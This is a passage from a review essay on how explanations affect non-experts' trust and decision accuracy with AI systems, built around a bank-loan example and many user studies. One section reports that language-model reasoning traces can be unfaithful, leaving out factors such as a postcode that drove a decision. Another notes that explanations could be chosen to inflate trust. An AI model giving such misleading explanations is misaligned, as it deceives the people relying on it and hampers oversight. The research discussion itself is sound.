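Woodcock and colleagues treat the second result as a sign that explanations matter more for an unfamiliar disease. They reason that people who recognised a migraine had no gap in their knowledge to fill. This is plausible, but the experiment is a poor test of it. The researchers didn't measure what participants knew and assumed they knew more about migraine than about temporal arteritis. About 90% of people thought temporal arteritis was at least moderately serious, compared with 30% for migraine, so fear could explain a difference as well as ignorance could. Responses to the two diseases differed even among people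 who received no explanation (p = 0.006).

Of the 195 people who left comments, 59 feared that the chatbot had missed something more serious. A list of the symptoms that pointed to migraine wouldn't reassure someone worried about a stroke, because it wouldn't show why the system ruled out a stroke. Similarly, a letter about her income may not satisfy an applicant who suspects that the bank refused her because of her postcode.

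### Can an empty explanation raise trust?

In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said she had to make copies, which is no reason to go first.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues looked for the same effect in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They asked 30 people to use a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten people got no explanations, and ten got real ones, for example that the app used her age, weight and height to calculate how many calories she needed. The other ten got placebo explanations, such as a request to enter these details "because the algorithm takes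 them into account".

The table shows how many of the ten people in each group agreed with three statements, which are paraphrased here.

| Statement | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| The app and its algorithm are trustworthy | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| I understood how the app processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |

The placebo raised trust almost as much as the real explanations. It also made more people feel they understood the app, although it contained no information about how the app worked.

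Eiband and colleagues did not run significance tests because the groups were so small, but a difference as large as 2 against 9 is unlikely to be luck. However, the experiment can't show that placebos work as well as real explanations. Six people strongly agreed with the first statement after real explanations and three after placebos, a difference that could be chance or a real advantage. All 30 participants had a background in IT, so the results may not apply to non-experts.

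The experiment still casts doubt on any study that compares an explanation only with no explanation, because an uninformative chart or paragraph might have raised people's trust just as much. The egg experiment and the loan game both have this problem, since neither had a placebo group. Much of the literature probably has it too, because few user studies include one. Eiband and colleagues therefore recommend using a placebo as a baseline.

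Placebo effects might also help explain why trust didn't rise in the admissions study. The control group there saw a list of the facts the model used, which may have reassured them as a placebo would. In the symptom checker study, even people who received no explanation watched the chatbot ask questions for about three minutes and then read a description of the disease. Woodcock and colleagues think viewers probably treated this as an explanation. If people gain most of their trust from the first thing that resembles a reason, better reasons would add little in either study.

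An explanation that looks wrong can lower trust, however. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports an experiment with three classifiers, which were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. Explanations did not raise stated trust in any of them, and they lowered it for the most accurate one. For the 76% classifier, random explanations lowered trust, but faithful ones had no significant effect. People distrusted the 3% classifier whatever explanation they saw.

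Similarly, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, even though they had seen its answers.

These results are compatible with the placebo effect, because readers find nothing to disagree with in an empty explanation. Few applicants would dispute that the bank's algorithm "takes your income into account". If the bank attributed a rejection to the application's reference number, the explanation would look absurd, even if the model had used that number. A bank that chose its explanations by how much they raised trust would therefore have a reason to keep them vague.

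All three experiments date from 2019. People have had much more contact with AI systems since then, and may now be less impressed by a sentence about an algorithm or less surprised by an odd explanation.

### Unwelcome results and too much detail

Explanations may matter most to people who get a worse result than they expected. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied students on an online course who graded each other's work, with an algorithm that calculated the final grade. Each of the 103 students (a figure from WARC, a marketing information service) received one of three levels of information. The middle level explained how the algorithm worked, and the highest added more information about the outcome.

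Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally at all three levels of explanation. Those who got a lower grade than expected trusted it less, unless they had received an explanation of how it worked. This benefit disappeared when Kizilcec added more information.

If loan applicants react in the same way, an explanation won't change the trust of those who expected the bank's decision. It might prevent a loss of trust among those who were confident of getting the loan but were refused. A study that averaged over all applicants could miss this effect, because this group may be a small minority.

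The evidence for this is thin. The 103 students were split across three levels of information, so each level had only about 34, and not all of them got lower grades than they expected. Kizilcec assigned the explanations at random but could not randomly assign which students got unexpectedly low grades, so those students may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how highly they thought of their own work.

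A newer experiment supports the finding that too much detail can reduce trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations of software agents that choose actions based on beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). A full explanation gives the agent's reasons for an action. A contrastive explanation gives only the reasons that distinguish the action from a particular alternative, such as the reasons for flipping a pancake one way rather than another.

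*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* found that people who received full explanations trusted the system less than people who received none. The system was trustworthy, so trusting it less was a mistake. The paper suggests that the full explanations were too long or too complex, but this is speculation. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, although people didn't consistently prefer them.

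More detail doesn't always reduce trust. In Sunny's loan game, people trusted the system more with the detailed explanation than with the basic one, although they complained that too much text or too many numbers tired them. In the admissions study, the most informative interface left trust almost unchanged. The content of the details may matter as much as the amount. A disappointed student who learns more about how the algorithm set the grade may find something new to dispute, while a long list of reasons for flipping a pancake may just be tedious. This is a reason for the bank to test a short letter against a longer one, preferably on people who did not expect a refusal.

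### Does it matter what is at stake?

Trust rose in the experiments on boiling eggs and planning meals but not in those on university admissions and medical diagnosis. The stakes could explain this difference, but so could the questionnaires, participants or control groups, which also differed between the experiments. The loan game is a counterexample, though a very small one, to the idea that explanations increase trust only when little is at stake.

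In most of these experiments, the participants had little at stake. The people who judged the admissions model weren't applying for a place, and Woodcock and colleagues recruited people without symptoms because it would have been unethical to risk misdiagnosing a real patient. The students in Kizilcec's experiment were an exception because the grades were their own, and an explanation did raise trust among those who got bad news.

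The stakes of a decision could plausibly change how well a placebo explanation works. Eiband and colleagues modelled their experiment on the version of the photocopier request that asked for only a small favour, and chose a low-risk app to match. They suggest testing placebos on riskier decisions, such as medical ones. Someone choosing lunch for an imaginary mother has little reason to read an explanation carefully, but an applicant refused a mortgage may read the bank's letter several times and is more likely to notice that it contains no reason.

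The bank could test this by sending some refused applicants a real explanation and others a placebo of the same length, then asking both groups how much they trust it. But if it lent to people in the EU, sending the placebo might break the law, since the CJEU requires the bank to tell applicants which of their data it used and how. It could use volunteers and invented applications instead, but the volunteers would have little to lose.

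## Do explanations help non-experts tell good advice from bad?

Explanations usually don't help non-experts tell good advice from bad. In most experiments with conventional explanation methods, people who saw explanations made about as many correct decisions as people who saw only the advice and the model's confidence. In some experiments, those who saw explanations followed the advice more often, even when it was wrong. Explanations did help when people could use them to check an answer with less effort than working it out themselves. Such explanations are easier to provide for solving a maze than for deciding whether to approve a loan.

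### Showing how sure the model is

A bank could give its officers the model's confidence instead of an explanation. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked 72 online workers to guess whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and for each fact, how many out of ten people who shared it earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more, each time making their own prediction before choosing between it and the model's. They gained five cents for a correct answer and lost two for a wrong one.

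Half of the participants also learned how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. They chose the model's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%, and if anything slightly less often when it was below 60%. The other half chose it about equally often at every level of confidence. Zhang and colleagues call this an improvement in trust calibration, but they measured people's choices, so strictly the improvement was in how well people calibrated their reliance on the model.

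The participants who saw the model's confidence still didn't make more correct decisions. When a person and a model disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so on any set of cases where the model is more accurate, it is right in most of the disagreements. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate even on the cases where its confidence was lowest. Participants who learned to doubt it on those cases could only fall back on their own, less accurate judgment. A loan officer might have a better judgment to fall back on if he had information about the applicant that the model lacked.

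In a second experiment, nine people saw a bar chart of SHAP scores instead of the model's confidence. They followed the model about equally often whether its confidence was high or low, much like the nine people in the comparison group, who saw neither. Groups this small could easily miss a moderate benefit from the chart. The comparison with model confidence is more convincing, because confidence had a clear effect in a group of the same size.

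Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because people without training in machine learning may just check whether the longest bar makes sense, even though they could in principle add up the bars to judge the model's confidence. Being married was often the main reason for predicting a high income, and it looked equally sensible whether the model's confidence was very high or barely above chance. Similarly, a loan officer would find "low income" just as reasonable whether the model gave the applicant a 5% or a 49% chance of repaying.

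Showing a model's confidence is useful only if the number is accurate. Zhang and colleagues checked that their model's stated probabilities matched how often it was correct. A bank would have to do the same, because some models report much higher confidence than their accuracy justifies.

### More agreement, whether the advice is right or wrong

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tabulated eight of the many studies that appear to show that explanations improve decisions. In all eight, the AI alone was more accurate than people were with its help. In one study, about loan defaults, the AI's help closed about 68% of the gap between people's own performance and the model's, so a lender would have done better by leaving the prediction to the model. People may make such gains just by complying with the AI, as in the earlier example of the officer's 30 disagreements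 with the model.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers in the US and kept about 100 for each version of each task. Some workers judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, others did the same for 50 book reviews, and the rest answered 20 logic questions from the US law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

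One group worked alone, another saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw explanations. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted text that supported the AI's answer, chosen by LIME or by one of the researchers. For the logic questions, a researcher wrote a short argument.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was also better than the AI alone. When they saw LIME's highlights as well, they were right 88% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

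The averages combine two opposite effects. Explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, except on the book reviews, where they made people 5% more accurate even when the AI was wrong. The AI was wrong on only eight of the 50 book reviews, so this gain amounts to less than half a review per person. Bansal and colleagues think people easily spotted the AI's mistakes on book reviews and learned to rely on it less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the people who judged book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered logic questions.

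The logic questions were a severe test because the researcher had written a plausible argument for every wrong answer the AI might recommend. LIME's highlights on the beer reviews had the same effect, even though, like a SHAP chart, they contain no argument written to persuade. The highlights may have encouraged people to read the sentence that supported the AI's answer and skip the one that contradicted it. Of the 138 people in the sample who mentioned using the explanations, only 17 said they used them to check the AI's reasoning.

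Bansal and colleagues tried to fix this by also highlighting evidence for the other answer when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their overall accuracy still didn't improve significantly. Those who doubted the AI still had to work out the right answer. People liked this version anyway. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw it with highlights chosen by a researcher rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

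*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. Because this average covers many kinds of explanation, some could still help and others harm.

### A readable model can distract from its own mistakes

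In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who can see a model's whole calculation are better at noticing when it goes wrong. They ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 online workers in the US, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions. Some people could see the model's formula and others could not, and the formula used either two facts about the apartment or eight. The two-fact formula included $1,000 for every square foot and $350,000 for every bathroom.

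In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. They didn't follow its predictions any more closely than people with the eight-fact black box, though most would have been more accurate if they had.

The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this overestimate less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003), even though the formula showed the cause of the mistake. Having any model could also make estimates worse for unusual apartments. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made better estimates than people with one.

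A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave almost the same results. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model, and those who were shown its formula were no worse than the others at correcting the model's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd layout, and that making their own estimates first had led them to notice it.

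They tested this idea on 800 more people. Without a warning, once again, people who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes less than people who saw the black box. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people corrected the model more, and the difference between the two groups was no longer significant.

The finding about mistakes comes from one or two strange apartments in each experiment and a single kind of model, but the evidence is still fairly strong because the samples were large and three of the four experiments had the same result. The finding weakens one argument for replacing the bank's black box with a scorecard, that officers would catch more errors, but it doesn't affect the other arguments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design the misleading apartments because they could see how much the formula added for a bathroom, and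 a developer or auditor looking for faults in a scorecard would have the same advantage. An officer working through a queue of applications isn't looking for faults in the formula, and might benefit more from a message that an application is unusual.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest why explanations so often fail. A person who receives advice can do the task alone, check the advice, or accept it, and accepting it takes no effort. An explanation makes people more likely to check only if it makes checking easier. In a reading test, studying the AI's reasons can take as long as reading the passage. When an AI estimates the calories in a meal by listing the ingredients, checking the total means guessing the calories in every ingredient, which is no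 easier than guessing for the whole plate.

A simple formula captures the choice between checking and accepting. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability *p*, a check catches a share *q* of its errors, and each error caught is worth *v* to the person. Checking is then worthwhile if its cost *c* satisfies

$$c < p\,q\,v$$

If the bank's model is wrong on one file in ten, a check catches half of its errors, and each error caught is worth £200, the officer should spend no more than £10 worth of time checking each file. An explanation can help by lowering *c* or raising *q*. A chart of 40 SHAP scores could easily do neither, because it takes time to read and may reveal few errors. The value *v* matters too, because if the bank bears the whole cost of a bad loan and the officer bears none, he has little reason to check, however good the explanation is.

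Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies in which people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In the first, with 340 people, explanations made no difference to overreliance on easy mazes. As the mazes got harder, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. Two more studies, with 340 and 286 people, found that explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to follow. In a fourth, with 114 people, overreliance fell as the payment for a correct answer rose. The last, with 76, found that people put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to understand, and on explanations of harder mazes. (The paper gives a total of 731 participants, although these five samples add up to 1,156, perhaps because some of the studies shared data.)

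The results fit the theory well, but a maze is an ideal case for it because anyone can trace a suggested route and see whether it runs into a wall. A loan officer can't check a prediction of default this way, since the outcome won't be known for months or years. The officer can still check the facts behind the prediction, for example by comparing the income on file with the payslip.

The account also fits two results described earlier. The paper-matching tool from Chen and Talwalkar's group highlighted passages that readers could compare for themselves. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the similar plates were probably easier to check than the lists of ingredients.

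Explanations also helped in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020). The system in this study answered questions about photographs, such as what a man was doing. Before seeing its answer, 90 people predicted whether it would be right. Some first saw explanations, which included maps of the parts of the picture to which the system had given the most weight. They predicted better than the control group, but the improvement was significant only when the system was wrong. We would expect this from the verification account, because it takes no expertise to see that a map highlighting a tree is a bad sign when the question is about the man.

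The evidence is weaker than it looks. Alipour and colleagues appear to have treated more than 10,000 predictions as independent, although they came from only 90 people in six groups of 15. Participants had to rate each explanation before making a prediction, so they couldn't ignore it as a busy loan officer might. They were predicting whether the system would fail, which is easier than finding the right answer. The explanations also took time. In sessions of up to an hour, the control group made 4,124 predictions and the group with every kind of explanation made 846, though the ratings account for part of the difference.

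### Making people think first

If people accept advice because that is easiest, designers can make accepting it harder. Techniques for doing this, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, include asking for the person's own decision before showing the advice and making them wait for an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues tested several in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the techniques reduced reliance on wrong advice but also on right advice. People also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

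A newer experiment, *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), compared forcing functions with explanations. In it, 108 people each answered 20 questions about planning meals for someone with diabetes. They answered each question first alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with both the AI's answer and one of six aids. The aids were a text explanation, a visual explanation, confidence levels, a request for the person's own feedback, questions written by the AI, and a chart of how well the person and the AI had done so far.

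The first result concerns the AI's advice, and the paper's counts allow a fuller analysis than the paper includes. The table shows what happened to people's answers when their first answer conflicted with the AI's.

| First answer | AI's answer | Cases | Changed after the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 481 | 200 became right (42%) |
| Right | Wrong | 203 | 94 became wrong (46%) |

People were no better than chance at telling when to switch to the AI's answer. The reliance scores described earlier were about 0.42 for RAIR and 0.54 for RSR, which add up to slightly less than the 1 expected from switching at random. Their accuracy still rose from about 65% to 68%, because the AI was right more often than they were. It was right 77.5% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

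Of the six aids, confidence levels have the clearest evidence of improving accuracy (p = 0.004). The request for feedback and the AI's questions, which were meant to make people think harder, did not significantly improve it. The paper's findings on explanations are contradictory. According to the abstract, text explanations improved accuracy. According to the results section, visual explanations did, but they are also listed there among the aids that made no difference. Only 18 people used each aid. They were all answering the question for the third time, so some of the improvement may have come from having another chance to think.

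An officer who records his own decision first, as the people in the third apartment experiment did, would at least have looked at the file before the model's reasons could direct his attention. But this takes time, and a bank that bought the model to speed up lending may not want its officers to assess every application before they see the recommendation. It could require this step only for files where the model's prediction is uncertain.

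### Do explanations make people too sure?

An explanation could also make people overconfident without changing what they decide. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand a complicated thing, such as a crossbow, until someone asks them to explain how it works.

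The researchers asked people to imagine they were private lenders on a website. A model predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven facts. A table showed 16 loan requests at a time, with cells shaded by SHAP score, red if they raised the predicted risk and blue if they lowered it. In the main online study, 107 people with university degrees rated their understanding of the model five times on a scale from 1 to 7. Most of them said they had no practical knowledge of AI.

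| Point in the study | Average rating of own understanding |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP scores | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight questions | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

In the test, people predicted the model's output for new borrowers. On average they got 2.66 of the eight questions right, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing, so they had learned something, but much less than they thought. In a smaller study, where a researcher supervised 40 people by video, the average score was similar, at 2.85, and ratings fell by a similar amount overall. Writing an explanation was enough to lower these people's ratings significantly.

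The study shows that people overrated their understanding, but it can't show that SHAP caused this. They already rated themselves at 4.33 before seeing any explanation. Nobody took the test without having seen SHAP scores, so SHAP might have improved people's real understanding as much as their ratings. The test was also harder than the rating scale implied. A rating of 4 meant a person thought they understood which facts mattered more than others, but they could be right about that and still fail to predict a borrower's risk to within 20 percentage points.

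Perceived understanding of a model, confidence in a decision, and trust are also different things, and most experiments in this area measured only some of them.

| Study | What people did | User confidence | Trust questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Chose between their own answer and the model's | Not measured | None; the paper treats choices as trust |
| Bansal and colleagues | Made decisions with advice | Not measured | None; people rated usefulness |
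| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Estimated prices with advice | In the model's estimate and in their own | None |
| Alipour and colleagues | Predicted whether the AI would be right | In that prediction | None |
| Chromik and colleagues | Predicted the model's output | In that prediction, plus a rating of understanding | None |
| Chen, Luo and Sra | Changed or kept their answers | Recorded with some of the aids | Before and after |

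Studies that measured two of these things often got different results for each. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula were more confident that the model was right than people with the eight-fact black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed it no more closely. The second experiment didn't reproduce the difference in confidence. In the diabetes study, both text and visual explanations significantly raised people's ratings of the system's reliability, but their ratings of trust fell slightly, by amounts that could be chance. The evidence that conventional explanations inflate users' confidence is therefore weaker than the evidence that they lead people to accept wrong advice.

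People also seem to read more into an explanation than it contains. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared several kinds of explanation and found that the kinds people considered especially easy to understand were those where they grasped what the explanation stated but did badly on questions about what it left out. In preliminary results, *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) found that people who saw Shapley scores wrongly believed they knew how to get a different outcome, and that only counterfactuals and transparent explanations significantly improved people's ability to get one. If a bank tells a refused applicant that her income lowered her score by 20 points, she may be sure she knows what to change without knowing whether she needs to earn another £2,000 or another £15,000.

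## What changes when a language model writes its own explanation?

Suppose the bank replaces its loan model with a language model that reads the application, recommends a decision and writes a paragraph of reasons. The same system now produces both the answer and the explanation, which is not the case with SHAP or LIME. Non-experts probably now see this kind of explanation more often than any other, because chatbots readily give reasons for their answers.

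A developer can get an explanation from a language model without choosing an explanation method, but her instructions affect the explanation much as a choice of method would. If she tells the model to explain why a refusal was correct, she will get an argument for refusing, whereas asking for the arguments on both sides will produce a different explanation of the same decision.

### Justifications, traces and summaries

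A justification is text that a model writes after an answer to support it. The bank could ask the language model why it refused the applicant, but a second model could also write the reply using only the application and the decision.

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that some models generate before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) includes a long trace in which the model DeepSeek R1 solves a calculus problem. Partway through, the model writes a passage questioning whether the rule it has just used is always valid, then proves the rule before continuing.

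A summary condenses the trace and may be written by a separate model. The summary of the calculus trace gives the main steps in order but leaves out the moment of doubt. According to Palod and colleagues, users of the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to see summaries rather than the traces themselves.

### Does the text reflect how the model reached its answer?

A justification may have no connection with how the model reached its answer. A trace is more likely to be faithful, because the model generates it first and the answer builds on it. But a trace can leave out other things that influenced the answer. The trace from the bank's model could cover income and missed payments at length without mentioning the applicant's postcode, even if the model refused her because of it. A summary of that trace would leave out the postcode too, and might lose other details.

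Palod and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Yanda Chen and colleagues and by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, as showing that models' traces are not always faithful. They also cite work from 2025 and 2026 in which the correctness of a trace was only loosely related to that of the answer, and in which models could answer correctly even when their traces meant nothing to a reader. Kambhampati co-wrote this second group of papers, so they are not independent support for his group's view.

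"Not always faithful" could describe reasoning traces that mislead in 1% of cases or in half of them. The difference matters less to the loan officer than it seems, because he can't tell from the text which traces are misleading.

The bank can partly check the model's reasons by swapping postcodes, as described earlier, and running the model several times on each application in case its answers vary. If some decisions change but the postcode never appears among the reasons, the reasons are unfaithful. Passing this check is much weaker evidence than failing it, as with the automatic tests of other methods.

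### Surer, but hardly more accurate

People tend to overestimate how often a language model is right when they read its explanations. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed questions to 301 people in the US, along with explanations of the answers written by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. The participants, most of whom had no expertise in the subjects, estimated the probability that each answer was correct without seeing the model's confidence.

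In the first experiment, with 122 people, the models explained their answers in their usual way, and people overestimated the models' accuracy. In the second, with 179 people, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. An applicant who gets a full page of reasons may therefore be more confident that the bank is right than one who gets three lines.

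The overestimate may be a different size in everyday use. The researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. People who expected the models to do as well as they usually do would have been too confident whatever the explanations contained. That doesn't explain the effect of length, which the researchers varied deliberately.

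Steyvers and colleagues also partly fixed this problem by matching the wording to the model's confidence, so that a model with low confidence gave a hesitant explanation. People's estimates then came closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. The models therefore had useful information about their own reliability that their usual explanations did not convey. The bank could try the same if it first checked the model's confidence against past loans.

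A smaller study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), found a similar gap between user confidence and accuracy in a proxy task, in which 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The accuracy gain, measured on about 700 questions, could easily be due to chance. For one type of follow-up question, accuracy fell by two percentage points.

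Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of answers to general knowledge questions. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong, but sources and inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers. This fits the account that explanations help when they make answers easier to check, because a reader can look up a source or notice a contradiction without knowing the answer.

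### A language model commenting on another model's advice

The bank could keep its existing model and have a language model comment on each recommendation. *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on predictions of whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year and whether a defendant would reoffend. A conventional model gave advice that was right 76% of the time on income and 62% on reoffending. GPT-4 then wrote a short comment on how each fact about the person might have contributed to the prediction.

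GPT-4 had no access to the workings of the model it was discussing, so its comments were plausible guesses. The researchers also wrote in their instructions that the aim was to enhance trust in the AI's advice. When GPT-4 made the predictions itself, it was right only 59% and 56% of the time.

In the first experiment, 134 people predicted income and 150 predicted reoffending. Some saw only the advice. Others also saw GPT-4's comments, either all at once or one at a time in random order. The comments made no significant difference to accuracy or to how often people followed right or wrong advice. Each group had only 40 to 61 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

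Li and colleagues then built software that chose which comments to show. It estimated what the person would decide alone and combined that with the model's prediction to get a target decision, which in their tests was usually more accurate than either. It then used data from the first experiment to predict how each comment would affect the person. It showed the comments most likely to lead to the target and stopped when more would not help.

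The second experiment tested this across six conditions, with 447 people in the income task and 397 in the reoffending task. In both tasks, people who saw the chosen comments followed wrong advice significantly less often than people who saw the advice without comments. They were also significantly more accurate on income, but the paper reports no such gain over that group for reoffending. They did not reject right advice significantly less often.

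The software selected which comments to show. For income, 51% of the comments it showed supported the model's prediction when the prediction was right, but only 21% did when it was wrong. Participants didn't have to work out from the comments when to doubt the model, because the software had already made an estimate and picked comments to match. Li and colleagues warn that somebody could use the same technique to push people towards unfair decisions. If the bank had a target decision that was more accurate than its model, it would be more open to show the loan officer that decision directly.

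### Which explanations help people spot wrong answers?

Palod and colleagues directly compared the main forms of language-model explanation. They wanted participants who could follow an explanation but couldn't easily verify the answer without one. They therefore recruited high school graduates, who knew some mathematics, physics and chemistry but mostly not enough to solve problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam.

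Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. They received $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgment. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer only
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace, which GPT-4o-mini wrote
- the answer with a justification, in which another model, DeepSeek V3, argued that it was correct
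- the answer with arguments from DeepSeek V3 both for and against it

The main measure was what the paper calls false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers judged correct}}{\text{all answers judged correct}}$$

Despite its name, this measures reliance. It can fall because people accept fewer wrong answers or more right ones, so the table shows both. The difference column is calculated from the two before it.

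| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

People who saw only the answer could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Those who saw arguments for and against the answer accepted the fewest wrong answers and had the lowest false trust. People who saw only arguments in favour accepted more answers, both right and wrong, than people who saw only the answer.

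The paper's conclusions go further than these figures support. According to its abstract, traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, and only two-sided arguments improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong. But people who saw the trace accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often than people who saw no explanation, and accepted wrong answers about as often. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was as large as with two-sided arguments. People who saw the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone.

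Palod and colleagues also state that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust, although people who saw only the answer had the highest rate. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to those people's limited knowledge. That may well be the reason, but it doesn't show that explanations increased false trust.

The paper also doesn't report significance tests, and the groups were small. Based on the percentages, people who saw both sides accepted seven more of the 96 right answers and seven fewer of the 96 wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. The 15-point improvement in the difference column has a margin of error of about 20 points, even if we treat every judgment as independent. The results are a good reason to test two-sided arguments again before relying on them.

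The best type of explanation would also depend on how often the model is right. When half the model's answers were wrong, people judged about 60% of all answers correctly with either the trace or the two-sided arguments. If the model were right nine times in ten and people behaved the same way, they would judge about 72% of answers correctly with the trace and 66% with the two-sided arguments. If it were right only one time in five, the figures would be about 52% and 56%. A bank that loses far more from a bad loan than from a lost customer might still prefer the two-sided arguments for a model that is usually right, at least when the model recommends approval.

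### What the reader already knows

Before seeing each answer, people said whether they knew the solution immediately, might solve the problem with more time, or couldn't solve it. The table gives the false-trust rate for each level of familiarity.

| What people saw | Knew it immediately | Might solve it with time | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 29.2% | 51.0% | 54.3% |
| Trace | 33.3% | 41.3% | 43.9% |
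| Summary of the trace | 21.4% | 44.9% | 48.1% |
| Arguments for | 33.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 28.6% | 35.7% | 45.9% |

People who might have solved the problem had much lower false trust when they saw arguments in favour of the answer, but the arguments made almost no difference to people who couldn't have solved it. This may be because readers need some knowledge to find the weak step in a one-sided argument. A loan applicant usually doesn't know how to predict defaults, so the last column is closest to her situation. A letter that only defends the refusal might not help her judge it.

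Two-sided arguments had the lowest false trust in the middle column. Palod and colleagues also recommend them for people who cannot solve a problem at all, but for that group the trace did slightly better on both false trust and accuracy (58.9% versus 56.7%).

The first column is the least reliable. Few people claimed to know a solution immediately, so 21.4% may represent as few as three wrong answers out of 14. Those who did also knew less than they thought, judging only 62% to 80% of the answers correctly.

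Knowledge of AI, like knowledge of the subject, might affect how much people trust misleading explanations, but the evidence is very thin. In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), people rated their trust in explanations that defended wrong answers. Trust averaged 4.68 out of 7 among people unfamiliar with AI and 4.17 among those who described their knowledge as expert. But the first figure comes from 28 ratings, about as many as one participant gave, and the second from about five people. Fan and colleagues call these groups too small for statistical comparison, and trust didn't fall steadily with familiarity in the groups between them.

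### Why arguments on both sides might help

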